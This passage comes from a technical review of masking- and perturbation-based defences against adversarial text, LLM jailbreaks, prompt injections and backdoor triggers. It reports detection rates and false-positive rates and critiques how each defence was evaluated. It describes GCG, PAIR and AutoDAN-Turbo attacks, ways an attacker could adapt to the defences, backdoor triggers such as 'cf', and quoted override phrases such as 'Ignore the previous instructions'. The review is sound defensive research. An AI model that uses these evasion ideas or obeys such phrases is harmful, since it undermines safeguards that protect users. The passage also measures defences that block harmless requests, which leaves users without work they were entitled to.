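| Texts | AUROC, low confidence | AUROC, GradMask | False positives at 95% recall, low confidence | False positives at 95% recall, GradMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
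| IMDb | 0.92 | 0.95 | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| AG News | 0.94 | 0.96 | 24.6% | 9.3% |
| SST-2 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 58.9% | 38.5% |

GradMask and detecting attacks by the classifier's low confidence on the unaltered text have similar AUROCs, and on SST-2 low confidence does better. Much of the signal is therefore available without masking. But GradMask causes far fewer false positives at high recall, so masking adds information that confidence on the unaltered text lacks.

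Another of their experiments casts doubt on the assumption that ordinary text tolerates masking. They masked every token in turn and kept the largest change in confidence, which should find the attacker's word more reliably than a gradient can. But at 95% recall, the false-positive rate rose from 12% to 73% on IMDb and from 17% to 51% on AG News. Clean news articles had an average score of 0.41, compared with about 0.03 under GradMask. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 pairs of texts, but they suggest that many clean articles contain some word whose removal greatly changes the classifier's confidence. If so, GradMask's low false-positive rate on long texts depends on not masking that word, which a method that deletes each word in turn cannot avoid.

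Scores also varied widely between clean texts. With one token masked, clean IMDb reviews had a mean score of 0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.120. Since the score can't be negative, a spread this wide means that most reviews scored close to zero and a few scored much higher. Those few are the likely false positives.

Moon and colleagues tested GradMask on WinoGrande, a set of reasoning puzzles in which changing one or two words of a sentence changes the answer. GradMask's AUROC dropped to 0.61, and it had to flag 91% of clean sentences to catch 95% of attacks. They think a more accurate classifier would help, since theirs solved only 72% of the puzzles. They may be right, but the same result would also be expected if natural text near the classifier's decision boundary reacts to masking much as attacked text does.

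These experiments don't show how much of the instability comes from the attack. GradMask's clean texts are the originals of the attacked ones. Attack programs normally skip texts that the classifier already gets wrong, so the clean sample probably contains too few hard cases. GPS uses benign texts from the same datasets but doesn't match them to the attacked texts for confidence. A better test would pair each attacked text with a clean one that the classifier labels with equal confidence, then compare the effect of the same masking on both. If the difference disappeared, the detector would be measuring ambiguity, and it would wrongly flag people who write ambiguous text.

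### Masking to keep the label right

In *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2025), Yang, Yang and colleagues use MASK tokens at two stages. During training, they add MASK tokens equal to 20% of each text's length at its start and keep all its words. To classify a new text, they mask the 20% of its tokens that are rarest in the training data and run the classifier once. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, another encoder, with and without this defence. MR is another collection of short film reviews.

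| Texts | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | TextFooler, undefended | TextFooler, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.6% | 91.9% | 4.6% | 63.3% |
| AG News | 92.8% | 92.8% | 19.1% | 82.3% |
| IMDb | 91.4% | 91.9% | 10.3% | 76.3% |
| MR | 85.7% | 86.0% | 6.5% | 55.2% |

On each dataset, the defence's average accuracy under attack was 1.4 to 9.9 points higher than the best earlier method's. Yang and colleagues took most of the earlier methods' results from the original papers rather than rerunning the methods. Some of those results cover only one or two of the four attacks, so the smaller margins may not mean much.

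Masking often hides words that the attacker didn't change. In IMDb reviews attacked with TextFooler, the rarity rule masked 89% of the altered tokens, but 69% of all the tokens it masked were unaltered. In a clean text every masked token is unaltered, yet clean accuracy doesn't drop, probably partly because the classifier was trained on masked text. On SST-2 under TextFooler, accuracy was 41.7% with masking only in the incoming text, 30.4% with masking only in training, and 63.3% with both. Accuracy under attack declined when more than 30% of tokens were masked, which Yang and colleagues attribute to lost meaning.

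*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) makes 11 copies of a text, masks a random 30% of the tokens in each, fills them in with BERT, and then classifies the copies and takes a vote over the predictions. On AG News, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 16.5% to 84.0%, compared with 68.6% for RanMASK, the voting method whose certificate the previous section explained. Accuracy on clean text was 95.6%, compared with 95.9% without a defence. The IMDb results are based on only 100 reviews.

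Some of MaskPure's gain comes from hiding information from the attacker. TextFooler uses the classifier's scores to choose which word swaps to keep. Accuracy under attack was 69.3% when MaskPure reported each label's share of the votes, and 84.0% when it reported only a score of 1 for the winning label and 0 for the rest. Both rules pick the same winner, so the extra 14.7 points come from depriving the search of feedback. Gietz and Kalita acknowledge that such defences mislead attacks' greedy searches, and they call for attacks that cope better with voting.

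### What carries over to prompts

A prompt detector is itself a text classifier. An attacker who rewords an injection until the detector passes it is doing what TextFooler does to a film review, and a defender could use GradMask or GPS to look for traces of the rewording. But such traces are evidence of tampering rather than malice, so these methods could miss an injection that gets past the detector in its original wording. That injection may lie far from the decision boundary, where the detector's wrong verdict is stable. A defender also cannot apply GradMask directly to the main language model's answer, because the model writes free text instead of choosing among a few labels.

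If the labels were malicious and benign, unchanged accuracy on clean text in these robustness results would not rule out more false positives. For example, on a test set with equal numbers of benign prompts and attacks, a defence that raises both recall and the false-positive rate by four percentage points leaves accuracy unchanged.

The false positive rate probably depends heavily on the length of the text. GradMask's false positives were lowest on film reviews, which it cut off at 200 tokens, and several times higher on single sentences, where one mask removes a larger share of the evidence. Many prompts are as short as those sentences, but others include whole documents, which are far longer than any text in these experiments.

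The method's performance also depends on the classifier. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to guess the words behind MASK tokens, so a gap is familiar to them, and masking may affect models without that training differently. Even with such encoders, further training can make the instability score unreliable. Moon and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of BERT on attacked texts to make it more robust. GradMask's AUROC stayed at 0.95 on AG News but fell from 0.81 to 0.34 on SST-2, which means that clean texts usually had higher instability scores than attacked ones. A defender who retrains the detector would have to test the masking method again.

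The attackers in the GradMask experiments were also trying to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the masking could keep swapping words after the label flipped, until the text was far from the decision boundary. By the margin calculation above, this would lower the instability score but require more changes to the text.

Yang and colleagues also tried their method on two large language models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, used as classifiers. They asked each model to find the altered words, masked them, and had the model label the result using masked examples. Accuracy under attack rose by 12 to 20 points on AG News and by 0.5 to 7 points on SST-2. Each accuracy was measured on only 100 texts and has a margin of error of up to about nine points, so the SST-2 gains could be chance. The results cover only attacked texts, so they don't show how often a language model would find "altered"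 words in a clean text and change its label after masking them.

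## Experiments on jailbreak prompts

When researchers moved masking from film reviews to jailbreaks, the goal changed to blocking harmful requests, whether or not anyone had tampered with the wording. Most of the early tests used suffixes made by GCG, which altering the prompt reliably defeats. It is harder to establish how altering affects harmless prompts, because the tests of these defences either used short, plain requests or measured something other than false positives.

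### Erasing tokens from attacked prompts

Kumar and colleagues tested erase-and-check on 520 harmful requests from the widely used AdvBench collection and 520 safe prompts they generated with ChatGPT. They used two detectors, Llama 2 and DistilBERT. They instructed Llama 2 to classify each text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, on part of the data and kept 120 harmful and 120 safe prompts for testing it.

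They then adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT detector itself. The detector caught every harmful test prompt without a suffix, but none with a 20-token suffix. It caught more than 90% when they also ran it on a random 30% of the 20 possible fragments of each prompt, or six fragments. The detector was the same in both conditions, so the gain came from the erasing.

Only 30% of the samples include the clean request, so at least 60 of the 90 points must come from fragments that still contained part of the suffix. A shortened suffix therefore usually stops working. But GCG had optimised each suffix only for the full prompt, so an attacker who knew about the sampling could look for a suffix that also works when shortened.

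The greedy variant, which erases one token at a time, did about as well. Twelve suffix tokens reduced the detector's recall to zero, and nine rounds of erasing raised it above 94%. The variant flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts. A third variant, which uses gradients to choose the tokens, reached 76% recall after 100 steps, but Kumar and colleagues give no false-positive rate for it.

They also ran the detector on safe prompts with and without erasing, which few of the other experiments do. With nothing erased, DistilBERT flagged none of the 120 safe prompts. It flagged two (1.7%) when they erased blocks of up to 10 tokens, and still two when they raised the limit to 20 and then 30. With so few prompts, the true rate with erasing could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. Llama 2 labelled more than 97% of safe prompts correctly when they erased only from the end. Its accuracy fell faster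 when they erased blocks from anywhere in the prompt, and they stopped at 12 tokens because it had become too inaccurate and too slow.

The steady 1.7% false-positive rate doesn't show how the rate grows on longer prompts, because the safe prompts are so short that there is soon nothing left to erase as the limit rises. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 increases the number of fragments of an average prompt, which has 14 tokens, only from 95 to 104. The task was also easy, since all the harmful prompts came from one source and all the safe ones from another, and the detector separated them perfectly when there was no attack.

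A later re-run of erase-and-check suggests a much higher false positive rate. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with erase-and-check on IFEval, a set of 541 instructions with checkable requirements such as a minimum length. Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, fulfilled 47.0% of them without a defence and 26.3% with erase-and-check. Erase-and-check doesn't change the prompts it lets through, so it presumably blocked 44% of the instructions that Vicuna would otherwise have fulfilled. The share is also 44% for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, as one would expect if the filter blocked the same prompts for each model. On AlpacaEval, a collection of general user requests, the loss was between 20% and 27%.

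Even the smaller losses on AlpacaEval are several times the 2% to 3% that Kumar and colleagues measured. Some of the gap may come from the choice of filter, since a detector that wasn't trained on fragments makes more mistakes on them. Prompt length probably contributes too, because IFEval instructions usually list several requirements and so produce many more fragments than a 14-token prompt does.

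### Damaging characters

The first tests of SmoothLLM, a defence based on a vote across the main model's responses to damaged copies of a prompt, also used GCG. Without a defence, GCG's suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues compared three ways of damaging the prompt: replacing scattered characters, inserting new ones, and overwriting one continuous stretch. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded on either model.

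Two copies with 10% of the characters replaced already lowered the success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Part of this drop comes from the voting rule, since the attack has to work on both copies to win the vote.

Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for the number of copies and the amount of perturbation on the attacks. Their headline results use the best combination, which makes the defence look somewhat better than it is. They also built an adaptive attack by optimising suffixes against a version of SmoothLLM that perturbs tokens, which lets GCG compute gradients. Those suffixes worked no better against the real defence than ordinary ones.

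To see whether voting over altered copies of a prompt is needed, Robey and colleagues compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter. The filter runs once on the unaltered prompt, measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and flags the prompt if the score is too high. Against GCG, an attack that appends an unreadable suffix, the filter lowered the average success rate across four models from 23.75% to 0.5%, and SmoothLLM lowered it to 0.75%. The altered copies therefore don't improve recall for a defender concerned only with unreadable suffixes.

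SmoothLLM's perturbed copies helped more than the perplexity filter against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites a harmful request in ordinary language until the target complies. PAIR's average success rate was 53% without a defence, 36% with the perplexity filter and 21% with SmoothLLM. On Vicuna, however, 47% of the attacks still worked under SmoothLLM, compared with 82% without a defence.

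Robey and colleagues report how accurately the defended models answer benchmark questions, not a false-positive rate. One benchmark, PIQA, has two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. When they used 20 copies of each prompt and overwrote 5% of each copy, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost about a quarter of its margin over chance. With 10 copies and scattered replacements, accuracy dropped to 62.1%.

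They describe the defended and undefended scores on two other benchmarks as particularly close, but scores on those benchmarks could not fall far before reaching chance. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, Llama 2 dropped from 33.8% to 23.2% with ten copies and 5% scattered replacements, which is no better than the 25% expected from guessing. On ToxiGen, which asks for a yes-or-no judgement, it started at 51.6%, when guessing would score about 50%.

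Robey and colleagues also propose a variant meant to avoid this loss by answering the original prompt when the vote allows it. They report that it restored performance on an instruction-following benchmark to the undefended level and kept attack success about as low as before. The rule as printed can't produce these results, because it returns the answer to the original prompt whenever the copies fail to jailbreak the model, and for a GCG attack that answer is the harmful one. The version they ran probably returns the original answer only when none of the copies leads to a refusal.

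Heavily perturbing a prompt can also cause a failed attack to be counted as successful. When Robey and colleagues replaced 20% of the characters, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Their GCG test counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a jailbreak, so it counted this harmless reply as one.

### How much depends on the judge

The choice of judge also affects benign prompts. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, where they ran several defences on the same data. Besides SmoothLLM, they tested RA-LLM, a 2023 method that randomly drops part of the prompt instead of changing characters. They used its default settings, which drop 30% of the text from each of up to 20 copies and stop early once the verdict is clear. For both methods, the judge checked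 responses for refusal phrases such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", and a prompt counted as an attack if enough of its copies were refused.

The tests for false positives used 400 AlpacaEval requests and 2,000 short factual questions from the QNLI dataset. One question is "How many reptiles have been discovered in the Amazon region?", where replacing 10% of the characters changes six of them. With Llama 2 as the main model, SmoothLLM flagged 58% of the AlpacaEval requests and 91% of the QNLI questions. RA-LLM flagged 24% and 55%.

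When Candogan and colleagues inserted characters instead of replacing them, SmoothLLM's false positives dropped to 31% and 69% on the same prompts with the same judge. But they don't report how the judge classified Llama 2's answers to the unaltered questions, so some of the remaining false positives may not be caused by the alterations. A reply such as "Sorry, I don't understand the question" would also count as a refusal, though it would still leave the user without an answer.

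Results varied widely between main models. On GPT-4o-mini, SmoothLLM flagged fewer than 1% of benign prompts but caught only 11% of GCG attacks and 12% of PAIR attacks, and RA-LLM caught no GCG attacks. With a keyword judge, both methods depend on how readily the main model refuses damaged text. Llama 2 refuses it readily, so they catch nearly all attacks but also block many harmless questions. GPT-4o-mini seldom refuses it, so they flag few prompts of either kind. SmoothLLM separated attacks from benign prompts well only on Llama 3, where it caught all 50 GCG attacks and 17 of 20 PAIR attacks, with false-positive rates of 2.8% on AlpacaEval and 9.7% on QNLI.

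Candogan and colleagues then kept SmoothLLM's altered copies but replaced the keyword judge with Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content. On Llama 2, the false-positive rate dropped to zero on both benign sets, while recall stayed at 99.75% for GCG and rose from 93% to 97% for AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. So the very high false-positive rate came from combining damaged text with a crude judge. A rate of zero doesn't mean that users got useful answers, because Llama Guard checks for unsafe content, and a reply saying that the model can't understand the question is safe.

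The high recall with Llama Guard is also weak evidence that altering the prompt helps. Candogan and colleagues kept only the attacks that Llama Guard judged successful, so it should flag nearly all of them from the main model's answer to the unaltered prompt. That would take two model calls instead of twenty. A fair test would use attacks chosen by a different judge and apply Llama Guard to both the original answers and the answers from the altered copies.

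### Noise in the embeddings

Lin and colleagues aim to make better use of the main model's own safeguards by choosing the perturbation carefully. An attack program begins with a request that the model refuses and revises it many times before one version succeeds. They argue that successful versions must therefore be rare and surrounded by failed ones, so a small perturbation in the right direction should bring the refusal back, whereas a benign prompt has no refusal nearby. Their method searches for a perturbation that makes the main model refuse, and flags the prompt if it finds one.

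Lin and colleagues apply the disturbance to an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. The effect of changing words is hard to control, since deleting "not" can reverse a sentence while deleting "a" changes almost nothing. The defender can shift an embedding by a chosen amount, and tokens with related meanings tend to have embeddings near each other. They also tried adding noise to the model's deeper layers, but this took much more noise and rarely led to a refusal, perhaps because a disturbance at an early layer has more layers in which to grow.

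Disturbing the last token of the prompt worked best, ahead of disturbing words that a language model had picked out as harmful or as part of a fictional frame. The choice of which numbers in the embedding to change made no difference, nor did changing twenty instead of one. The final method disturbs the last token and some randomly chosen ones, so the defender doesn't have to identify suspicious words.

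The amount of noise is harder to choose. Lin and colleagues scanned strengths from −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05, or about 1,200 settings per prompt. They write the strength as a squared length, which can't be negative, so it is presumably a signed shift. They expected weak noise to leave the answer unchanged, moderate noise to produce a refusal and strong noise to produce gibberish. Gibberish appeared mostly above 20, but below that, refusals and unchanged answers alternated as the strength increased, so a defender can't simply pick one good setting.

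A pattern in the successful disturbances made the search faster. For about 1,000 of them, Lin and colleagues looked up the vocabulary token nearest to the disturbed embedding. If it wasn't the original token, it was usually one of a handful. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, the fragment "oH" accounted for 52% of cases and three tokens together for 90%. On Qwen2.5, the most common was "aquarium", at 59%. Lin and colleagues call these anchor tokens and have no explanation for why these particular tokens bring refusals back. Finding them took 30 attacked prompts at about one hour each on a consumer graphics card, and a defender has to find them only once per model.

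To check a new prompt, the method moves the chosen embedding towards each anchor in turn, trying four points along the way. If the model never refuses, the method switches to random strengths and narrows the range whenever the output turns to gibberish. The search ends at the first refusal or after a fixed number of tries.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on prompts that had already jailbroken the model. It caught 99% of GCG prompts on Vicuna and all of them on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. For PAIR, it caught 100% on Vicuna and 87% on Qwen2.5. They also report 100% for PAIR on Llama 2, but PAIR never succeeded against the undefended Llama 2 in their tests, so that figure can rest on few prompts, if any. For suffixes found by random search, it caught 88% on Vicuna, 100% on Llama 2 and 98% on Qwen2.5. For an attack that adds example dialogues and special formatting tokens, it caught at least 99%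 on all three models.

AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of persuasion strategies and uses them to write fluent prompts, was much harder to detect. The method detected 65% of AutoDAN-Turbo's successful prompts on Vicuna, 68% on Llama 2 and 52% on Qwen2.5. Lin and colleagues write that a suitable disturbance exists for every attack, but with a limited number of tries, their search failed to find one for the remaining prompts. When they trained AutoDAN-Turbo against the defended model, its overall success rate rose from 26% to 33% on Vicuna and from 10% to 17% on Llama 2, but barely changed on Qwen2.5.

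Every test prompt had already got past the model's safeguards, but the noise may not account for all of the detection, because the search also gives the model many chances to refuse. If a model's answers vary from run to run, an attack that succeeded once may fail on the tenth attempt even without noise. Sending the unaltered prompt as often as the noisy one would separate the two effects, but Lin and colleagues report no such control.

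### Benign prompts under the same noise

The noise affects benign prompts in much the same way, except that the model doesn't refuse them. Weak noise leaves the answer more or less unchanged, and strong noise produces gibberish. Gibberish doesn't count as a refusal, so it doesn't get the prompt blocked. The user never sees the noisy outputs, because the model answers the original prompt when the search finds no refusal. In this respect the method is better for users than SmoothLLM, which returns an answer to a damaged prompt.

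When Lin and colleagues scanned all strengths on benign prompts, none led to a refusal, but in the larger test the search found some that did. The false-positive rate was 1% on AlpacaEval for Vicuna and Llama 2, 2% on IFEval for Llama 2, and zero in the other three combinations of model and benchmark. The change in helpfulness is consistent with these rates. Llama 2's score on IFEval fell from 38.3% to 37.5%, about what blocking 2% of prompts would cause.

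These rates are notably low for a flag-if-any rule. With 50 independent tries, an overall rate of 1% would require a false refusal chance of only 0.02% per try. But the errors may not be independent and may cluster on a few prompts, as with erase-and-check.

Both benign sets consist mainly of ordinary tasks. A request for a recipe is far from anything the model would refuse, but a question about how malware spreads may be much closer, so the search that restores a refusal for a jailbreak could also find one for that question. The reported rates don't include a separate test of such prompts.

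When a defender can reach a model only through a paid interface, Lin and colleagues run the search on an open model and convert the disturbed embeddings back into words. They then send the altered prompts to the target model and flag the original if any of them is refused. GPT-4.1 refused 33% of PAIR attacks with one altered prompt per attack and 71% with many. For Gemini 2.5, the rate rose from 27% to 83%. They give no false-positive rate for this version, though it matters more here than for the original method because this version goes back to replacing whole words and gives each benign prompt many chances of being refused.

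### Reading the first tokens instead

Candogan and colleagues developed a detector called single-pass detection because running many copies of a prompt takes a lot of computation. Their detector doesn't alter the prompt. As a language model writes each token of its answer, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The detector takes the 50 highest probabilities for each of the first five tokens, 250 numbers in total, and passes them to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups.

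The idea is that a jailbreak forces an answer that the model wouldn't normally give. One or two openings usually have most of the probability when the prompt is benign, but Candogan and colleagues found that the probability is spread over more openings when the prompt is an attack. "Single-pass" means one request to the main model. The model still has to produce five tokens, but it would produce them anyway when answering.

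The table gives recall and false-positive rates in per cent. The first six rows come from Candogan and colleagues and use QNLI as the second benign set. The other rows come from Lin and colleagues and use IFEval instead. The two teams used different attack prompts, so small differences between their results mean little. Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner are safety models that read the unaltered prompt.

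| Method | Main model | Recall, GCG | Recall, PAIR | False positives, AlpacaEval | False positives, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, replaced characters | Vicuna | 99.7 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 46.1 |
| SmoothLLM, replaced characters | Llama 3 | 100 | 85 | 2.8 | 9.7 |
| RA-LLM | Vicuna | 98.7 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 33.9 |
| RA-LLM | Llama 3 | 100 | 15 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Single-pass detection | Vicuna | 99.0 | 79.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
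| Single-pass detection | Llama 3 | 98 | 85 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Embedding noise | Vicuna | 99 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Embedding noise | Qwen2.5 | 100 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Vicuna | not given | 74 | 0 | 4 |
| GuardReasoner | Vicuna | not given | 99 | 38 | 24 |

On Vicuna, single-pass detection needs no altered copies of the prompt and catches far more PAIR attacks than SmoothLLM at the same false-positive rate on AlpacaEval. On Llama 3, the two catch about the same share of attacks, but single-pass detection flags fewer benign questions. Among the altering methods in the table, only embedding noise catches most PAIR attacks on Vicuna, and it has few false positives. Its advantage over an unaltered filter is smaller for AutoDAN-Turbo. On Vicuna, GuardReasoner caught 76% of those prompts and embedding noise caught 65%, but GuardReasoner also flagged many more benign prompts. Lin and colleagues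 didn't adjust the thresholds to equalise the false-positive rates, so the comparison doesn't show which method has the higher recall at a given rate.

A detector can misclassify unfamiliar text even if it doesn't mask prompts. Single-pass detection, when trained only on GCG attacks, caught 98% of other GCG attacks on Vicuna but only 5% of PAIR attacks and no AutoDAN attacks. Unfamiliar benign prompts can also cause many false positives. With Vicuna as the main model, single-pass detection flagged 67.6% of programming tasks of a kind missing from its training data. After Candogan and colleagues added 200 such tasks to the training data, the rate dropped to 8.6%. With Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% even without those tasks.

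### The cost in model calls

SmoothLLM calls the main model ten times per prompt in its usual setting, and RA-LLM averaged about ten calls in tests by Candogan and colleagues. JailGuard also needs one call for each variant of the prompt. Self-denoised smoothing needs two calls per copy, one to fill the gaps and one to classify the result. Single-pass detection needs one call, and the service can use the output as the start of its answer.

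Running time depends on more than the number of calls. On Vicuna, Candogan and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds per prompt for single-pass detection, 4.4 seconds for RA-LLM and 23 seconds for SmoothLLM with ten copies. Robey and colleagues reported about 4.2 seconds for SmoothLLM with the same number of copies on the same type of processor, and their time hardly rose between two copies and ten. They probably ran the copies in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

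Erase-and-check uses a separate detector, which can be far smaller than the main model. With DistilBERT as the detector, it took 0.3 seconds to check every version of a prompt with one block of up to 30 tokens erased. Checking every version with up to six scattered tokens erased took 28 seconds per prompt, because even a 14-token prompt has about 6,500 of them.

Embedding noise uses most of its extra model calls on benign prompts. Lin and colleagues report that their random search needed between 3 and 18 tries on average, depending on the model, to reach its final detection rate. But a search stops early only if the model refuses, so on a benign prompt it normally continues until the tries run out. They show results for limits of 50 and 300 tries. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 prompts, 1,000 of them attacks, a limit of 50 would add about 50 million calls. If all the attacks came from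 AutoDAN-Turbo and the main model were Vicuna, the service would catch about 650 of them, which is roughly 77,000 extra calls per attack caught. At the 1% false-positive rate measured on AlpacaEval, it would also block 9,990 harmless prompts.

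## Experiments on injected instructions and hidden triggers

Masking part of a jailbreak can expose the harmful request, but if the masked part is an instruction planted in a document, only an ordinary document remains. The same problem arises with backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later switches on with a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger. The trigger can be as harmless as "please".

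To detect either an injected instruction or a hidden trigger, the defender can hide part of the input and watch what the model does. If hiding a few words changes the answer drastically, those words may have been steering it. If the model behaves the same way with the user's request hidden, something else in the input is probably steering it.

### UniGuardian: hiding a few words at a time

*UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) looks for words that steer the answer. The model first answers the full prompt. The defender then makes copies of the prompt and replaces a few random words in each with a mask token. By default, there are twice as many copies as words in the prompt, and the number of masked words per copy is the prompt's length raised to the power 0.3. A 50-word prompt gets 100 copies with three words masked in each, so each word is masked in about six copies. With only a few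 copies and few masked words in each, the masks would often miss the words that steer the answer.

The masked copies don't produce answers of their own. The defender attaches the original answer to each copy and records the logits, the raw scores the model gives to every possible next token, at each position in that answer. The shift for copy $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\sigma(L_{i,j})-\sigma(L_{b,j})\big)^2 ,$$

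where $k$ is the number of answer tokens, $L_{i,j}$ stands for the logits at token $j$ under the masked copy, $L_{b,j}$ for those under the full prompt, and $\sigma$ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. The defender converts the shifts into z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The highest z-score is the prompt's suspicion score. If the shifts have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.004, and the copy that hides "Ignore" has a shift of 0.030, the suspicion score is 5.

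A z-score compares the copies of one prompt only with each other, so a short question that every mask disrupts equally doesn't score high. But a benign prompt can still score high if one word matters far more than the others, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that masking such a word can change the model's behaviour. They prove that masking trigger words disrupts the attacker's output more than masking other words does, but only by assuming that the model is sufficiently more sensitive to the trigger. The proof doesn't limit how high benign prompts can score.

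The highest z-score also tends to grow with the number of copies. If the shifts were independent, normally distributed noise, the highest z-score would average about 1.9 for a 10-word prompt with 20 copies and about 3.0 for a 200-word prompt with 400. A single threshold could therefore flag long benign prompts more often than short ones.

Lin and colleagues tested UniGuardian on five sets of prompts with four models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Two sets already contained attacks. They added an instruction to half of the samples in the other three, which told the model to ignore previous prompts and print a letter of apology. They kept only the attacks that worked. The table shows the AUROC with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model. The last column gives the results for a language model asked to answer yes or no to whether the prompt should go through.

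| Test set | UniGuardian | SmoothLLM | Asking a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Open questions | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Text messages | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

UniGuardian's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.90 across all four models and was the highest in 17 of 20 comparisons. The comparison probably overstates its advantage slightly, because a yes-or-no answer gives a single operating point and tends to have a lower AUROC than a graded score from an equally good detector.

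The main results don't include a false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, but AUROC allows a rough estimate. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.80 would mean a recall of about 32% at a 5% false-positive rate. Catching 90% of attacks would mean flagging about 54% of benign prompts. The real scores may be distributed differently, but a detector with error rates like these would be hard to use where attacks are rare.

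UniGuardian did much better on backdoors, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.999. For this test, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on data in which 5% of the examples paired a trigger, either "cf" or "I watched 3D movies", with a fixed refusal. Hiding one word may be enough to disable a trained trigger, whereas the planted 17-word instruction to apologise may still work with three words missing.

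School maths problems are a likely source of false positives because their answers depend on a few numbers, so hiding one can change the answer even in a clean question. In a test on such problems, an added rule required the model to refuse any question containing "cf", and the defender hid one word at a time. Masking still separated triggered questions from clean ones well, with an AUROC of 0.93 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.96 on the 70-billion one. On the smaller model, an older method called ONION, which looks for words whose removal makes the text more probable, did equally well.

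### MELON: hiding the user's task

An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to read a calendar or send an email. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their agenda, and an attacker has planted a calendar entry telling the agent to email the user's bank details to a stranger. If the agent follows that instruction, it makes a tool call unrelated to the user's request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by running the agent a second time without the user's request. It raises an alarm when the agent behaves the same way in both runs, whereas UniGuardian treats a large change under masking as a sign of attack.

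After each tool output, MELON runs the agent again on everything the tools have returned so far, replacing the user's task with a neutral instruction: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." It stores any tool calls the agent makes in this masked run, then converts them and the original run's calls into vectors. If any original call has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a stored call, MELON stops the agent before it acts. If the calendar contains no injected instructions, the masked run should produce a summary and no tool calls, so the original calls have nothing to match.

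Storing the calls matters because the two runs can make the same call at different times. The original agent may finish the summary before it sends the email, while the masked agent sends the email immediately. Without the stored calls, the share of successful attacks rose from 0.95% to 1.75% in a test with GPT-4o. It rose to 2.70% when Zhu and colleagues deleted the user's task instead of replacing it, and to 17.33% when they compared whole responses instead of just tool calls.

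MELON was evaluated on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office agents with 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user task and an attack. The table gives percentages for GPT-4o. Results under attack are averages over four attack styles.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
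| None | 16.1 | 69.1 | 80.4 | – |
| MELON | 0.24 | 58.8 | 68.0 | 9.3 |
| MELON, user's request repeated | 0.32 | 68.7 | 76.3 | not given |
| GPT-4o asked to find injections | 1.3 | 20.8 | 81.4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier | 2.6 | 21.3 | 38.1 | 61.9 |

MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 tasks (9.3%), so the true rate for tasks of this kind could be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a given web page. The masked agent is told to execute any instructions, so when it finds the same list it makes the same calls, which triggers the false alarm. A request to set up a program by following its installation guide would probably cause the same problem.

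Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, since the agent would act on text that nobody has checked. They have a point, because an attacker who can edit the to-do list can control the agent. But the user still doesn't get the work done, and delegating tasks this way is an ordinary use of an agent. MELON raises these false alarms because a legitimate request and an injection can both make the agent follow a document. This differs from the false alarms of a classifier that flags text because it has gaps, since MELON never scores the masked text for maliciousness.

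When there were no attacks, GPT-4o completed 78 of the 97 tasks without a defense and 66 with MELON. At least three of the 12 lost tasks must have a cause other than false alarms, perhaps variation between runs.

Whether MELON is better than asking GPT-4o to look for injected instructions depends on how common attacks are. MELON stops an agent only when the agent is about to follow an injection, so the agent completes far more tasks under attack. GPT-4o stops the agent whenever it detects an injection, even one the agent would have ignored. If 1% of tasks were under attack, the agent would complete about 68% of all tasks with MELON, 76% with MELON and a repeated request, and 81% with GPT-4o as the detector. But MELON lets through fewer attacks, 0.24% compared with 1.3%. All four attack styles used fixed wording such as "Ignore the previous instructions", which probably made them easier for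 a detector to recognise in the unaltered text.

Changing the similarity threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 has little effect. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack stayed between 67% and 68%, and attack success at about 1%, presumably because matching calls are similar enough to exceed all of these thresholds.

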